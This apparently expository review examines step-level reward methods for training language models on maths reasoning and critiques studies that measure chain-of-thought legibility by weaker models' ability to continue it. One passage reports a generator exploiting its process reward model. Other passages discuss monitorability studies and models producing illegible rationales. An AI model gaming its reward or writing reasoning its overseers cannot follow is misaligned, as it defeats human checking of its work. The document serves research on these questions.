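weight in the preferred solution = e^(γrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γrⱼ)

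weight in the rejected solution = e^(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−γrⱼ)

High-scoring steps therefore count most when training makes a solution more likely, and low-scoring steps count most when training makes one less likely. The researchers set γ to 0.5, which makes the effect mild. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can count more than 1.65 times as much as another. For example, the steps of the cinema solution have soft labels of 0.75, 0.875, 0.125 and 0. If that solution were rejected, its steps would get weights of 0.21, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.31, instead of 0.25 each.

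Collecting the training data for the reward model behind these weights took unusually little compute, about 8.5 hours of A100 time. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step 1 if its solution ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't. Each solution is one continuation from each of its own prefixes, so this amounts to labelling with N = 1. A single label is very noisy, but a model trained on many of them can learn the success rate by averaging over similar prefixes. Drawing more continuations per step changed best-of-15 accuracy by only about a point. Uesato and colleagues had trained their outcome reward model in much the same way.

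For each problem, the team then paired each of the four right-answer solutions with the highest average scores with each of the four wrong-answer solutions with the lowest, which gave 16 pairs. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 77.7% / 28.2% | 70.7% / 24.8% | 79.6% / 28.9% | 81.4% / 30.5% |
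| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% / 32.6% | 62.3% / 23.4% | 80.1% / 31.8% | 82.0% / 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.4% / 51.7% | 87.3% / 51.7% | 86.6% / 52.9% | 87.9% / 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 88.3% / 53.9% | 27.3% / 20.0% | 88.4% / 54.9% | 89.3% / 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO improved every model by 1.0 to 3.7 points. It also did best on two harder test sets from outside the training data, except in one case where it scored 0.8 points below the starting model. But DPO is a poor stand-in for answer-only training here, because a fall from 88.3% to 27.3% means that the training run broke down. The result is therefore little evidence of how much a model can learn from final answers.

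Some of the stability may come from smaller updates rather than from the scores. The weights add up to 1 within each solution, so Full-Step-DPO averages over the steps, while DPO sums over them. The paper treats the method as equivalent to DPO when γ approaches 0, but even then the updates are smaller by a factor equal to the number of steps.

### A reward after every step

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected, lowers the probability of tokens that led to worse results, and limits how much a single update can change the model. With an outcome reward model, the generator gets one reward, at the end of the solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang and colleagues instead rewarded the generator at the end of every step, using their process reward model's score.

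| Training | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, MATH | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own right-answer solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

These early results only partly support step rewards. Mistral trained with step rewards scored 2.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 points higher on MATH than Mistral trained with rewards from a learned outcome model. But the training problems came with reference answers, so a program could have checked the answers directly, as later answer-only training does.

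The researchers also tested whether the process reward model could still choose among the new generator's solutions, with 256 candidates per problem. On the 500 held-out MATH problems, it was more accurate than majority voting before the training (37.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). The later gap is only six problems, but the outcome reward model also fell behind voting there, with 41.3%. On GSM8K, the process reward model stayed ahead, with 88.4% against 87.4%. Peiyi Wang's team thinks the reward model had become too weak for the improved generator and suggests repeating the cycle with a new reward model. Using the scores to weight the votes still gave the best results on both sets, 43.5% on MATH and 89.1% on GSM8K.

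### Adding up raw scores or adding up progress

Reinforcement learning trains a generator to increase its total reward, so the step rewards should add up to something sensible to maximize, which raw scores don't. For example, suppose we compare the faulty cinema solution with a second one that reaches the right answer in two steps. Starting from the problem alone, 4 of 8 attempts succeeded.

| Solution | Successes out of 8 | Sum of raw scores | Sum of progress |
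|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, wrong answer | 6, 7, 1, 0 | 0.75 + 0.875 + 0.125 + 0 = 1.75 | 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.75 − 0.125 = −0.5 |
| Two steps, right answer | 6, 8 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 0.25 + 0.25 = +0.5 |

With raw scores, the wrong solution gets the same total reward as the right one because it has more steps and its early steps scored well. Repeating the right solution's first step would raise its total to 2.5 if the completer's success rate stayed at 0.75. Scoring progress instead would give the repeated step zero, because the success rate didn't change.

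The sums of progress come out correctly for any solution. Write q₀ for the success rate from the bare problem and q₁ to q_T for the rates after each of T steps. Then

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (q_T − q_(T−1)) = q_T − q₀

Every intermediate rate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After the last step the answer is already written, which makes q_T equal to 1 or 0 whatever the completer. And q₀ is the same for all solutions to a problem. Total progress therefore ranks solutions exactly as the answer check does. (If a trained model supplies the scores, the intermediate terms still cancel, but q_T is only the model's guess.)

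This is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, a result from 1999 that Zheng Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) apply to reasoning in *Linking Process to Outcome*. A designer chooses any function Φ of the current state, called the potential, and replaces the original reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ here is the discount on future rewards. The theorem guarantees that any behaviour that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. With no discount and the success rate as the potential, the added terms are the progress of each step. The usual convention sets the potential to zero once the solution has ended, so the total is the answer reward minus q₀. Progress on its own gives the same total, since its final term q_T already is the answer reward.

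Reinforcement learning often credits a step with all the reward from that point on. Because of the cancellation, step t then receives q_T − q_(t−1), the final result minus a number that was fixed before the generator wrote the step. Subtracting that number makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, so the choice of completer would have no lasting effect on what the generator learns. Setlur and colleagues credited each step only with its own progress, so that the completer would have an effect. The guarantee doesn't cover this method, so using a perverse completer could train the generator to write the bad step.

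Researchers have tried other ways of combining step rewards. Zheng Zhang and colleagues train a model to predict h, the probability that a step is the one that makes the solution impossible to rescue, and they reward the step with log(1 − h). For three steps with h = 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −1.61. Their sum is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the solution is still sound, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16. No reward is positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. Another method, PURE, uses the minimum instead of the sum. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PURE credits every step up to the worst one with the lowest score in the solution, and later steps add nothing. The wrong cinema solution therefore gets 0 and the right one gets 0.75.

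### Fresh continuations during training

PPO normally estimates success rates with a second network, the *value network*, which learns alongside the generator to predict the final reward from any prefix. The change in its prediction from one token to the next serves as that token's credit. The value network is typically about as large as the generator, as Yang and colleagues note, so it takes a lot of memory. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that value networks also work badly on mathematical reasoning, ranking alternative next steps barely better than chance.

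VinePPO estimates success rates by sampling continuations instead of using the network's predictions. For each solution in training, the current generator writes K continuations from the start of every step, and the share that succeed is the estimated success rate at that point. VinePPO credits every token in a step with that step's progress, the change in success rate from its start to its end. After the last step, the result of checking the final answer is used as the success rate. The generator doesn't train on the continuations. Because VinePPO uses no reward model, it avoids the problem in the *Math-Shepherd* check, where the reward model fell behind as the generator improved.

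In the faulty cinema solution, VinePPO would reward the first two steps and give most of the penalty to the third, which contains the mistake.

VinePPO's step scores help because training uses only a limited number of solutions. Averaged over all possible solutions, they would push the model in the same direction as the answer reward, since VinePPO uses the generator as its own completer. In a sample of MATH solutions, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. Answer-only training makes all of those steps more or less likely at random, while VinePPO barely changes their probability.

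The team trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with 64 solutions per problem for every method. The comparison included ordinary PPO, as well as GRPO and RLOO, which both credit all tokens equally. The team tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO. VinePPO was the most accurate. Its iterations generally took longer, but it passed the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time. It also did better on test problems at any given level of training accuracy, so faster fitting of the training set doesn't fully explain the gain.

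The amount of computation depends heavily on the length of the rationales. For a solution of ten steps with 40 tokens each, eight continuations from the beginning of every step come to 17,600 tokens. The paper gives a speed of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, so this takes about 3.5 seconds. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens in 100 steps, and scoring that one solution the same way would require about 4 million tokens and more than 13 minutes. Dividing the rationale into ten long pieces instead would cut the total to 440,000 tokens, but each score would then cover a tenth of the rationale.

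### Step rewards from a model trained on answers

PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gets step rewards without drawing any continuations. It builds on a reward model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which is itself a language model. To score text, one compares the probability that this model gives it, π_φ, with the probability under a fixed reference model, π_ref. The reward for step t is

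r_t = β log [ π_φ(step t given the prefix) / π_ref(step t given the prefix) ]

Training uses only final answers. σ turns the sum of a solution's rewards into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and cross-entropy pushes that prediction towards 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose β = 1 and a solution has two steps, and the reward model assigns the first step twice the probability that the reference model does, and the second step a quarter of it. The rewards are +0.69 and −1.39, their sum is −0.69, and the predicted probability of a right answer is one in three.

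Nothing in this training tells the model how to divide the total among the steps, yet the division isn't arbitrary. The probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible continuations of a prefix add up to 1. It follows that, if the reference model continued a prefix in every possible way,

sum of rewards so far = β log ( average of e^(total reward / β) over the continuations )

The right-hand side has the same form as Hanning Zhang's in-between label, with η = 1/β. A step's reward is the change in this quantity, so it measures a kind of progress, with the reference model as the implied completer. Counting continuations averages checked answers, whereas the implicit reward averages the reward model's own scores for solutions that nobody has written or checked, so if those scores are wrong, the step rewards will be wrong too.

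Avoiding continuations makes it practical to keep the reward model up to date. Cui and colleagues estimate that counting successful continuations requires about ten times more sampled solutions for each step. PRIME instead updates the reward model during training, using the solutions the generator is already writing and their answer labels, and needs no separate phase for training a reward model. The generator's credit combines the step rewards with the answer reward, each measured against the average for the other solutions to the same problem. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that the method applies only where a result is simply right or wrong.

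Evidence on the quality of the step rewards is mixed. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding step-level labels to the training data brought no further improvement, possibly because the answer labels already contain what the model can use. But Zheng Zhang and colleagues got weaker results when they used a fixed version of the implicit reward model to guide beam search on MATH500. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and 100 samples, it reached 52.6%, compared with 60.1% for a process reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels and 60.7% for an outcome reward model. PRIME might reduce this weakness because it keeps updating the reward model on current solutions.

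PRIME produced an average gain of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over the supervised model it started from. That gain includes whatever training on answers alone would have achieved. The trained model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model of the same size on seven benchmarks "with 10% of its training data". Figures on the model's Hugging Face page show that the 10% refers to supervised examples, of which Eurus used 230,000 and Qwen's model 2.5 million. The difference was smaller in reinforcement learning, with 600,000 sampled solutions against 2.1 million.

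### Comparisons with answer-only training

A direct comparison must use the same starting model and the same problems, and change only the reward. Zheng Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with several kinds of step reward, with and without the answer check, and tested it on six benchmarks. The last column is the unweighted average of all six.

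| Step rewards | Answer check | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| PRIME | yes | 81.2% | 29.4% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| PURE | yes | 82.4% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| log(1 − h) | yes | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 49.7% |
| Standard process reward model | no | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| PURE | no | 76.0% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
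| log(1 − h) | no | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 48.5% |

Two of the three methods that added step rewards to the answer check improved on all three benchmarks shown, by 1.4 to 6.2 points. The third, PRIME, gained on two but lost 9 points on Minerva Math. The standard process reward model, the closest to *Math-Shepherd*'s original approach, did clearly worse than answer-only training when used without the answer check. The researchers attribute this to the generator exploiting the reward.

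The averages are less reliable than the separate columns because they include two sets of 30 competition problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. On one of these sets, the log(1 − h) reward scored 43.3% without the answer check and 33.3% with it, a difference of three problems. That difference is most of the evidence for training without reference answers, since the same reward gains only 1.3 to 1.6 points over answer-only training on the three larger sets.

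Runs trained on equal data also don't use equal compute. The log(1 − h) model learned from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, whose labels took more than 20 million continuations, and the reward model has to score every solution during training. A strict test would let the answer-only run use the same amount of compute by giving it more solutions. In the ten-step example, the tokens VinePPO uses to credit the steps of one solution would be enough to write 44 more solutions to the same problem, though training on all of them would take extra compute.

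A more recent method, *SSVPO*, credits each step by considering alternative chains of reasoning. Over seven benchmarks, it reportedly achieved higher accuracy than GRPO, RLOO and VinePPO, with a gain of up to 11.6%, and used up to 18.1% fewer tokens. The token figure refers to the length of the reasoning, not the compute used in training.

The timing results for VinePPO come closest to a comparison at equal compute, because they include the time the generator spends sampling continuations. They favour step-level credit, but they cover only models of at most 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, where solutions are short and continuations take little compute.

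## Is reasoning that is easy to continue also clearer?

The methods described so far use the success rate to get more right answers out of a generator. Some researchers also treat it as a measure of *legibility*, which is how well a reader, human or model, can follow and check a rationale. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can take over a solution partway and finish it must have understood it.
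2. Nobody can take over a solution that skips steps or relies on private shorthand.
3. A completer's success rate therefore measures how clear the prefix is.

If reasoning that is easy to continue is also clearer, researchers can measure its clarity without asking anyone to read it. That would help wherever people or small models have to check the work of stronger models.

### Finishing without understanding

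*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes examples, written to instruct a judge model, that are also a good test of the argument. The question asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and each rationale gets a legibility score from 0 to 4. Gibberish scores 0, and so does a full calculation in German, when the question is in English. A description of clouds shaped like 9 + 16 and a bird that sings about the number 5 scores 2. A rationale that just states that the square root of 25 is 5 scores 4. Yet almost any current language model would answer 5 after reading any of them, so all four would have a success rate close to 1.

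The gibberish doesn't lower the score because the completer can solve the problem without help. On problems that the completer often fails, subtracting its success rate on the problem alone from the score corrects for this, because gibberish then scores zero.

Subtraction doesn't help when the prefix states the answer. If the cinema solution opened with "the cinema keeps 990 dollars", a completer that previously succeeded half the time could copy the number and succeed every time. The opening sentence would get the largest possible progress score without explaining anything.

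The second premise fails when the completer shares habits with the generator that people lack. Models trained on similar text may follow the same abbreviations or switches between languages, as with the German rationale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) offers a hint of this. In its tests, a judge model predicts another model's answers using a rationale. A Llama model's rationales improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but predictions of other models' answers by only 18.2. The paper attributes the gap to signals specific to each model. The gap could also arise because the models answer some questions differently, so a rationale that leads to one model's answer is a poor guide to another's.

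Length causes a different problem. A rationale that works out every product three times may help a weak completer more than one that does so once, because each repetition gives the completer another chance to use the result correctly. But a person may find the longer version harder to follow.

Clear writing can also score badly. A plainly worded but mistaken rationale may lead every completer to the same wrong answer. Putting 99 fractions over the common denominator 100! is easy to understand, but few completers can finish the resulting calculation.

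### Measuring transfer

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weaker models can continue the rationales of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 rationales from 12 open reasoning models on 5,000 MATH problems, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each rationale after every third sentence. The weaker models, or completers, were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), and each wrote one continuation of up to 1,024 tokens from every cut. The main results count only rationales that reached the right answer.

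The main measure, *first-order transfer utility*, is the completers' average accuracy over the whole course of a rationale. Write μ(x) for the share of rationales that a completer finishes correctly after seeing the first x% of the steps, averaged over the completers. Then

first-order transfer utility = [ μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100) ] / 50

If the completers always fail before the 60% mark and always succeed from there on, 21 of the 50 values are 1 and the score is 0.42. A generator scores highly if its rationales become useful early.

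*Second-order transfer utility* looks at where a completer first succeeds. If h(x) is the share of rationales in which this happens at x%, then

second-order transfer utility = −Σₓ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

This is the entropy of the first-success positions, scaled from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely to come at any of the 50 points. Roytburg and colleagues intend it to penalize generators that state the answer at the start or leave out essential logic until the end.

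The second measure doesn't quite do this, because it compares positions across rationales and not within one. A generator that stated the answer in one sentence, at a random point in each rationale, would get a perfect score. The measure also falls steeply as rationales get longer, with a correlation of −0.91. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, since a completer that guesses among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries, and a long rationale allows five tries within the first few percent of its length.

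The next table lists the generators by average accuracy on the three tests. The ranks cover all three tests, and a rank of 1 means the shortest rationales or the highest first-order transfer. The last two columns give first-order transfer on MATH, first with all prefixes and then with only those that don't yet contain the answer.

| Generator | Accuracy | Rank, shortness | Rank, transfer | MATH, all prefixes | MATH, no answer yet |
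|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 0.347 | 0.299 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 | 0.359 | 0.323 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.431 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 0.549 | 0.507 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 | 0.416 | 0.450 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 0.342 | 0.346 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 0.577 | 0.580 |
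| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 0.401 | 0.376 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 | 0.528 | 0.554 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 0.391 | 0.374 |

### Do the best models transfer worst?

According to the paper's abstract, rationales from the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. The efficiency claim is well supported, since the six models with the shortest rationales are also the six lowest in transfer.

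The part about performance doesn't match the table. The two GPT-OSS models fit the claim, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer. DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer. The four most accurate generators have an average transfer rank of 6, and so do the four least accurate.

Roytburg and colleagues support the claim with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. That figure pools 36 results, one for each generator on each test, so it mixes differences between generators with differences between tests. MATH has the highest accuracies and the lowest transfer, which makes the pooled correlation more negative regardless of any differences between generators. Within each test, the paper's figures give a correlation of about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With only 12 generators, none of these is distinguishable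 from zero. The paper's narrow confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling rationales and doesn't account for which generators were chosen.

The paper is also unclear about which problems the comparison covers. The main text limits it to problems that every generator solved, but the formula and the appendix include all the rationales with which each generator reached a right answer. If the appendix is correct, QwQ-32B, which solved 40% of the MATH problems, contributed an easier set than GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 96%. This would raise the transfer scores of the less accurate generators and could by itself produce a negative correlation.

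### Controlling for length and stated answers

First-order transfer rises with the length of the rationale, with a correlation of 0.68 overall and 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA. Part of this may come from comparing rationales at equal percentages of their length. Half of an average MATH rationale is about 1,080 tokens for Kimi-K2-Thinking but 290 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a completer gets far more text from Kimi-K2-Thinking.

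To control for length, Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the part of each transfer score that length predicts and ranked the generators again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one, which they take as evidence that transfer measures more than length. But this number adds almost nothing to the 0.68. If a score has correlation r with length, the remainder after subtraction always has a correlation with the original score of

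√(1 − r²)

which is 0.73 for the unrounded value of 0.685. (Rank correlations follow this rule only approximately.) On MATH and GPQA separately, the two rankings agreed much less, at 0.41 and 0.44. Something other than length does affect transfer, but the calculation can't tell whether it is clarity.

The control for stated answers is more informative. The researchers built detectors to find where a rationale first gives the correct answer, then recalculated transfer using only the prefixes before that point. In MATH rationales with a detected answer, the answer typically appeared about 87% of the way through, but in 16% of them it appeared before the halfway point. With this control, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first place to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three tests, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top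 three. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on the LSAT.

So much of Kimi's lead seems to have come from stating answers early. The control may exaggerate this effect, since a generator that states the answer early is left with mostly early prefixes, which are the least helpful. The control may also understate the effect, because the MATH detector missed about a quarter of the answer statements that the researchers had labelled by hand.

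The results partly support the abstract's claim once the stated answers are removed. Again within each test, the correlation between accuracy and transfer on the remaining prefixes is about −0.51 on MATH and −0.46 on GPQA, but still zero on the LSAT. The most accurate models may well write rationales that are hard for weak models to continue, but twelve generators are too few to establish this.

A further check on rationales with wrong answers shows that copying doesn't explain everything. If weak models only copied, the generators with the highest transfer should mislead them most when wrong. Transfer fell by 33 points on average, but the generators kept roughly the same order, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81 between the two rankings. Weak models were more likely to recover from the mistakes of generators whose correct rationales had helped them most.

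### Agreement between completers

The score of a single step can depend heavily on the completer, but the ranking of whole generators was fairly stable. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on the LSAT. Rankings from stronger completers, including one with 70 billion parameters, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93 on the problems where Roytburg and colleagues tried them. Averaging over many rationales and every prefix length probably evens out much of the variation in the scores of individual steps.

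The completer's model family still mattered. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-14B instead of Phi-3-Mini on a subset of MATH problems, transfer rose by 0.33 for the four generators built on Qwen models and by 0.24 for the other eight. The Qwen-based generators moved up two places on average. Comparing completers in this way can reveal habits shared by one family of models, but not habits that all the completers share and people lack, because every completer is a language model.

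### Can weak models check what they can continue?

If transfer measures clarity, weak models should also be better at judging whether high-transfer rationales are correct. Roytburg and colleagues asked three weak models whether complete rationales were fully correct. Some wrong rationales were natural failures on problems that most generators got wrong. The others were correct rationales into which Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted a mistake. The table shows the correlation, across generators, between first-order transfer and how well each weak model detected wrong rationales. Detection is again measured by an F1 score, which here combines the share of flagged rationales that were wrong with the share of wrong rationales that were flagged.

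| Weak model | Errors | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | inserted | +0.85 | +0.66 | +0.06 |
| Phi-3-Mini | natural | +0.81 | +0.59 | −0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | inserted | +0.84 | −0.30 | −0.63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | natural | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | inserted | −0.61 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | natural | +0.38 | −0.04 | −0.46 |

The best evidence for the clarity assumption is Phi-3-Mini's performance on MATH. With natural errors, its F1 was 0.80 on rationales from Kimi-K2-Thinking but 0.47 on those from GPT-OSS-120B. Controlling for length reduced the two MATH correlations to 0.75 and 0.58, left the second only marginally significant, and made Phi-3-Mini's LSAT correlations no longer significant.

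Roytburg and colleagues report in the main text that the MATH pattern holds for all three weak models. It does hold for the share of flagged rationales that were wrong, but the F1 correlation for Llama-3.2-1B on inserted errors has the opposite sign. That reversal means little because the model's accuracy was only 40% when correct and incorrect rationales count equally, and guessing would give 50%. The GPQA results are also hard to interpret because all three models were close to guessing. The researchers suggest that a weak model can recheck arithmetic from the text but can't check scientific facts it doesn't know.

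Reward model scores were barely correlated with transfer. On 1,761 problems that all 12 generators had solved, the correlations with first-order transfer were −0.08 and −0.09 for two general reward models and −0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang's team. The last result is understandable, because that model judges whether steps are correct, and a rationale can be correct throughout while leaving out details that a much weaker model would need.

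### Copying the answer or building on the reasoning

Even a large gain from a prefix doesn't show how the completer used it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguished two possible uses by having the completer either answer at once or reason further first. Three generators wrote rationales for problems from three benchmarks, and four weaker models completed them. The researchers divided each rationale into ten parts of similar length and took a majority vote over five samples at every prefix.

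When given the complete rationale, the completers nearly matched the generators. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The gap on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with many-part solutions, was 3.63 points. Working alone, the completers had scored 16% to 46% on AIME, and the generators 70% to 84%.

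When the completers had to answer immediately, the pattern of gains differed across the three benchmarks. On AIME, accuracy stayed low until late in the rationale, and all four completers improved almost together. In 94.5% of the cases where a completer eventually got the answer, it first succeeded only once the prefix contained the answer. The completers were evidently reading off the answer, so a high score is no evidence of how clear the preceding derivation was.

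Results on MMLU-Pro depended more on the completers. Their success rates differed before they had seen any of the rationale and converged only near the end. In 64.4% of cases, the first success came before the answer appeared in the prefix, which suggests that the completers were often relying on prior knowledge. On ZebraLogic, success rates all started low and then diverged, so some completers made better use of the same text than others. The first success came before the full solution appeared in 40.1% of cases, but by then the prefix contained, on average, 82.8% of the solution's parts.

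Letting the completers continue reasoning changed the results considerably. On AIME, 88.1% of first successes now came before the answer appeared. On ZebraLogic, the prefix contained, on average, only 37.7% of the solution's parts when a completer first succeeded. Completers can therefore build on unfinished reasoning as well as copy from it.

To find out what helped, Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 AIME prefixes that came before the answer and let a completer that had failed succeed for the first time. A judge model classified 235 as mainly supplying an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. Another 234 mainly supplied intermediate results, and 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

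Some of these first successes are probably luck. Suppose a completer's majority vote is right 20% of the time regardless of the prefix. If the answer appears after 70% of the rationale, there are six earlier prefixes, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%. The study would then record the first lucky prefix as the one that helped. Comparing each prefix with repeated attempts from the bare problem would distinguish prefixes that helped from lucky successes.

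The study also used agreement between completers, which can be measured without a reference answer, to decide when a prefix contained enough reasoning. On AIME, when the completers answered immediately, 67% of first agreements among all four came after the answer had appeared in the text. When agreement had to last for two prefixes in a row, the figure was 92%. Lasting agreement is a good sign that the text has settled the answer, but in this setting it mostly detects an answer that the text has already stated.

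These results suggest that continuation is a better measure of clarity when the prefixes stop before the answer, the completer usually fails without them, and the completer is free to keep reasoning. The main scores of Roytburg and colleagues fully meet only the last of these conditions, although their control for stated answers also meets the first.

### Ratings from people and judge models

Other researchers measure legibility by having someone read the rationale. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. They separately score *coverage*, which is whether the rationale contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the final answer. The two scores can differ a great deal. The German rationale for the triangle problem gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while the one that starts from the square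 root of 25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. Repetition and wrong turns don't lower either score as long as the text remains easy to follow.

Completion rate is closer to coverage than to legibility, because completion rate and coverage both concern whether a reader can get to the answer from the text. But the model completing the reasoning may fill in a missing step, even if that step is nontrivial and its absence is meant to lower the coverage score.

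Although the definitions refer to people, a judge model assigns the scores. Emmons and colleagues tested it by garbling rationales or removing steps, and the relevant score fell each time. This shows that the judge detects severe damage, but not that it ranks ordinary rationales as people would. On rationales that reached the right answer in difficult tests, five reasoning models all scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 100% for coverage. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% and 96.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% and 98.1%, yet they rank 11th and 3rd for transfer. The comparison is indirect because the rationales and most of the tests were different, but scores that are near the maximum for nearly every model can't explain large differences in transfer.

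Another judge-based study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), had a much less favourable result. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their rationales before answering coherently. Claude models wrote more legibly. Part of the disagreement over R1 may come from how the companies hosting the model ran it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment on GPQA with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no rationale scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original.

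Jose also used a judge's ratings to cut QwQ's rationales where they started to become illegible, then had another copy of QwQ answer immediately from the legible part. Wrong answers rose by 36%. The illegible text may have been useful to the model, but cutting a rationale short removes reasoning whether or not it is legible. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of legible text. When Jose sampled many responses to the same question, he found no real correlation between illegibility and performance.

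### Comparing the measures on the same rationales

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Five reasoning models received complete rationales from which another model had removed any explicit statement of the answer. The main measure was *consistency*, how often the models reached the same answer from the same rationale, whether or not that answer was correct. Unlike a success rate, consistency gives credit to a clear rationale that leads every model to the same wrong answer. On a set of medical calculations, sharing a rationale raised consistency from 25% to as much as 66%, and the models sometimes agreed on wrong answers.

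Consistency can also rise without a rise in accuracy. After reinforcement learning on the medical problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rationales raised the other models' consistency from 0.11 to 0.39, but those models' accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.30 to 0.29.

Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers then rated rationales for ten of the medical problems. They scored how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. Rationales with higher consistency got better ratings, while accuracy was less strongly related to the ratings. Pal and colleagues caution that the study compared only four ways of producing a rationale, so each correlation is based on just four averages.

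The models' average accuracy ranged only from 38% to 40% across the four methods, so it was unlikely to predict the clarity ratings. Rationales from GPT-OSS-20B led to an average accuracy of 39%, and those from DAPO-Qwen-32B to 38%, but participants rated the GPT-OSS rationales as significantly less clear. So two sets of rationales can help other models about equally even though people find one set less clear.

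The participants also judged the rationales without having to use them, since many lacked the medical knowledge to solve the problems. No published study appears to ask people to continue the same prefixes that weaker models continue, with the answers removed. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that human legibility could differ from what they measured. They have released their rationales, so other researchers could run that test on prefixes with known transfer scores.

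## What happens when a model is rewarded for reasoning that another model can continue?

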